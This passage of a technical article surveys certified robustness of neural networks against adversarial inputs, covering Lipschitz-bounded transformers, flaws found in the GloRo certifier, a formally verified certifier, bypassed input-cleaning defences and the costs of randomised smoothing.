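2. Attention divides its scores by d instead of √d. The usual √d suits queries and keys that point in random directions, but two perfectly aligned lists with entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of d.
3. There is no layer normalisation, and the activation is a smooth function scaled so that its slope never exceeds 1.
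4. After every training step, the method shrinks the weight matrices to keep their norms at or below a chosen ceiling.

They also found that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters a great deal. AdamW, a standard choice, puts no fixed limit on the spectral norm of a single update. With Muon, a newer optimiser, that norm is at most the learning rate η. Suppose ordinary weight decay of strength λ also shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step. In the worst case, its norm w settles where growth and shrinkage balance:

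w = (1 − λη) · w + η, so w = 1/λ

Weight decay imposes a strict bound under some optimisers but not under AdamW, so a team that wants such a bound may have to change its optimiser as well as its architecture.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. The table gives the ceiling on the norm of each weight matrix, the resulting bound for the whole network, the accuracy in per cent, and the largest activation they observed on a batch of text.

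| Network | Norm ceiling | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Enforced bound | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Enforced bound | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

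With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model loses nearly half its accuracy. To match the standard transformer, it needs four times as much text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³, which is effectively zero. The bound becomes this large because the averaged residual connections prevent growth only while each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Two matrices with norms of 16 can together enlarge a change in their input by a factor of 256, and the bound for attention also grows with the size of its inputs.

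The true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. The network with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ had a largest activation of only 160, about a thousandth of the standard network's, so it seems to operate far from the worst case. A tighter calculation might therefore give a much smaller bound. The constraints already help in practice, since the redesigned transformer trained stably with them and diverged without them.

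Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. Hu and colleagues avoided attention in LipNeXt because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### A guarantee for one kind of change

Even a good certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm, usually the 2-norm. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one grey level produces a change with a 2-norm of 1.5. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet for perturbation budgets of 0.14 and 1, both smaller than that.

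Physical attacks are much larger still. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list dozens that use printed patches, stickers, patterned clothing or projected light. If a patch covers 1% of such an image and changes every value beneath it by half the full range, the change has a 2-norm of about 19. Text needs a different measure, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel value can. Brau and colleagues describe a first certificate for text that counts how many characters or tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

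The budget is easier to change than the norm, because a 1-Lipschitz network returns a radius for every image and the user can compare it with any budget. But training determines which radii are common. Hu and colleagues required radii of up to 1.5 times the budget during training. When they trained their largest network for a larger budget, its clean accuracy was 16 points lower. A user who later wants protection against larger changes has to train the network again and accept more errors on ordinary images.

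Defences outside the model have this problem too. Randomised smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise also gives its certificate in the 2-norm. Users can raise the noise level without retraining, but only if the classifier can still recognise the noisier images.

### Errors in the certifier

The theorem behind a certificate concerns exact numbers, but a deployed certifier is a program that can contain mistakes. Globally robust networks (GloRo), a method that Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates a network's Lipschitz constant during training and uses it afterwards to certify predictions. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the published GloRo code.

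One flaw was a bug in how the program calculated the Lipschitz constant for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved as before, but the program computed a far smaller Lipschitz constant. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a 2-norm radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could publish a network altered in this way and mislead everyone who checked it with the standard code.

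Another bug made the program certify an output at every radius if all its scores were equal. Such an output has a margin of zero, so its certified radius should also be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces equal scores, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on three datasets. The third flaw came from rounding. When the weights were extremely small, the computed Lipschitz constant became zero, which implies an unlimited radius.

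Even with the code corrected, GloRo would overstate the radius if it stopped power iteration early, because power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below. These errors multiply across layers, so underestimating the norm of each of 32 layers by 1% overstates the radius by 38%.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with M₀ = M and repeats

Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ

Each round squares all the singular values, so the largest increasingly dominates. The Frobenius norm of Mₙ is at least its spectral norm, so taking its square root n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. For a 128 × 128 matrix whose singular values are all 1, this bound is 11.3 with no rounds and 1.001 after eleven. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate remains valid.

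Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language that checks programs against a mathematical specification. The certifier stores numbers as exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, though some floating-point issues remain elsewhere. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified GloRo code.

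The verified program is much more limited in other ways. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets. Within these limits, Tobler and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 57.7% clean accuracy and a CRA of 35.95% at about the usual budget, less than half the 78.1% they cite for the best unverified system. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the preparatory bounds took 20 minutes for a network trained on small images of clothing and several hours for the CIFAR-10 network, and the owner has to recompute them after every change to the weights. A new architecture may also need a new proof, since *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) notes that verifying a certifier for one architecture does not guarantee its soundness for others.

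### What external defences cost

The simplest external defences clean the image. Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet with an ordinary 50-layer residual network that was 76% accurate on unaltered images. When they averaged its predictions over 30 enlarged random crops of each image, the network labelled 40–60% of attacked images correctly. It labelled 30–40% correctly when they discarded random pixels and rebuilt the simplest image consistent with the rest, or when they reassembled the picture from small patches of clean photographs, a method called image quilting. After the network was retrained on transformed images, the best defences stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker knew the network and 90% when the attacker did not.

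However, the attacker in the first of these tests knew the network but not the defence, so the test did not meet Kerckhoffs's principle. Guo and colleagues hoped that randomness and the lack of usable gradients would also stop an attacker who knew both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that all five transformations were bypassed and that combining defences usually adds little protection beyond the strongest one. An attacker can average over the random choices. If a transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker can apply it and then compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of any cleaning step that preserves the picture.

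Cleaning can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that combining more transformations lowers it significantly, and describes later defences that replace fixed transformations with separately trained cleaning networks. Brau and colleagues say that input transformations, cleaning networks and detectors have followed a common pattern, in which a defence works against known attacks until someone improves or retunes the attack.

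Randomised smoothing avoids this pattern because it comes with a proof. If p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that receive the most common and second most common labels, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. Brau and colleagues explain that this is itself a Lipschitz certificate. After the conversion by Ψ⁻¹, the smoothed score of each class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier does. Averaging over noise thus imposes from outside the kind of limit that a 1-Lipschitz network has by design.

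The shares p_A and p_B are defined over all possible noise, so a program has to estimate them from a finite sample. The table shows the largest radius the program can certify if every sampled copy receives the same label, σ is 0.25, the user accepts a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate, and the processor classifies 2,000 images per second.

| Noisy copies | Certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
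| 100 | 0.38 | 0.05 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 50 seconds |

With 10,000 copies of each image, a camera that records 30 images per second would need 150 such processors, while a 1-Lipschitz network of the same speed would use 1.5% of one. At 30 images per second, a 0.1% chance of error per image allows about 108 invalid certificates an hour. A correctly computed Lipschitz certificate has no such chance of error. A user who needs only a label and no certificate needs far fewer copies.

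Smoothing works in principle with any classifier, but a classifier trained only on clear images may mislabel noisy copies. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) addresses this by placing a trained noise-removing network in front of the classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, so a customer can protect a model reached only through an online interface, as the paper demonstrates on commercial image-recognition services. The results came close to those of smoothing with a specially trained classifier only when the noise remover's designers had access to the classifier's internals. Smoothing also requires many queries, and at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images, one prediction based on 10,000 copies costs $10.

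The difference in speed matters most where a system has to respond quickly. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, applied Lipschitz limits to networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. One limit covers the network's entire output, so an attacker who wants to change many pixels' labels has to divide a fixed total among them. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the certified radii of the pixels whose labels change, an attack of size ε must satisfy

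R₁² + R₂² + … ≤ ε²

With ε = 0.5, for example, at most 25 pixels with a radius of 0.1 can change. To find the worst case for a whole image, the program takes the pixels in order of radius, smallest first, and counts how many fit within the limit. The answer is pessimistic because it may allow for output changes that no real input can produce.

Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 × 1,024 image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. They cite a more elaborate smoothing method that uses 153,600 noisy copies and takes 1,204 seconds per image. SNCF, the French state railway company, is one of the institutions behind the work, which suggests industrial interest, but the results come from benchmarks on recorded street scenes, not from a system in service.
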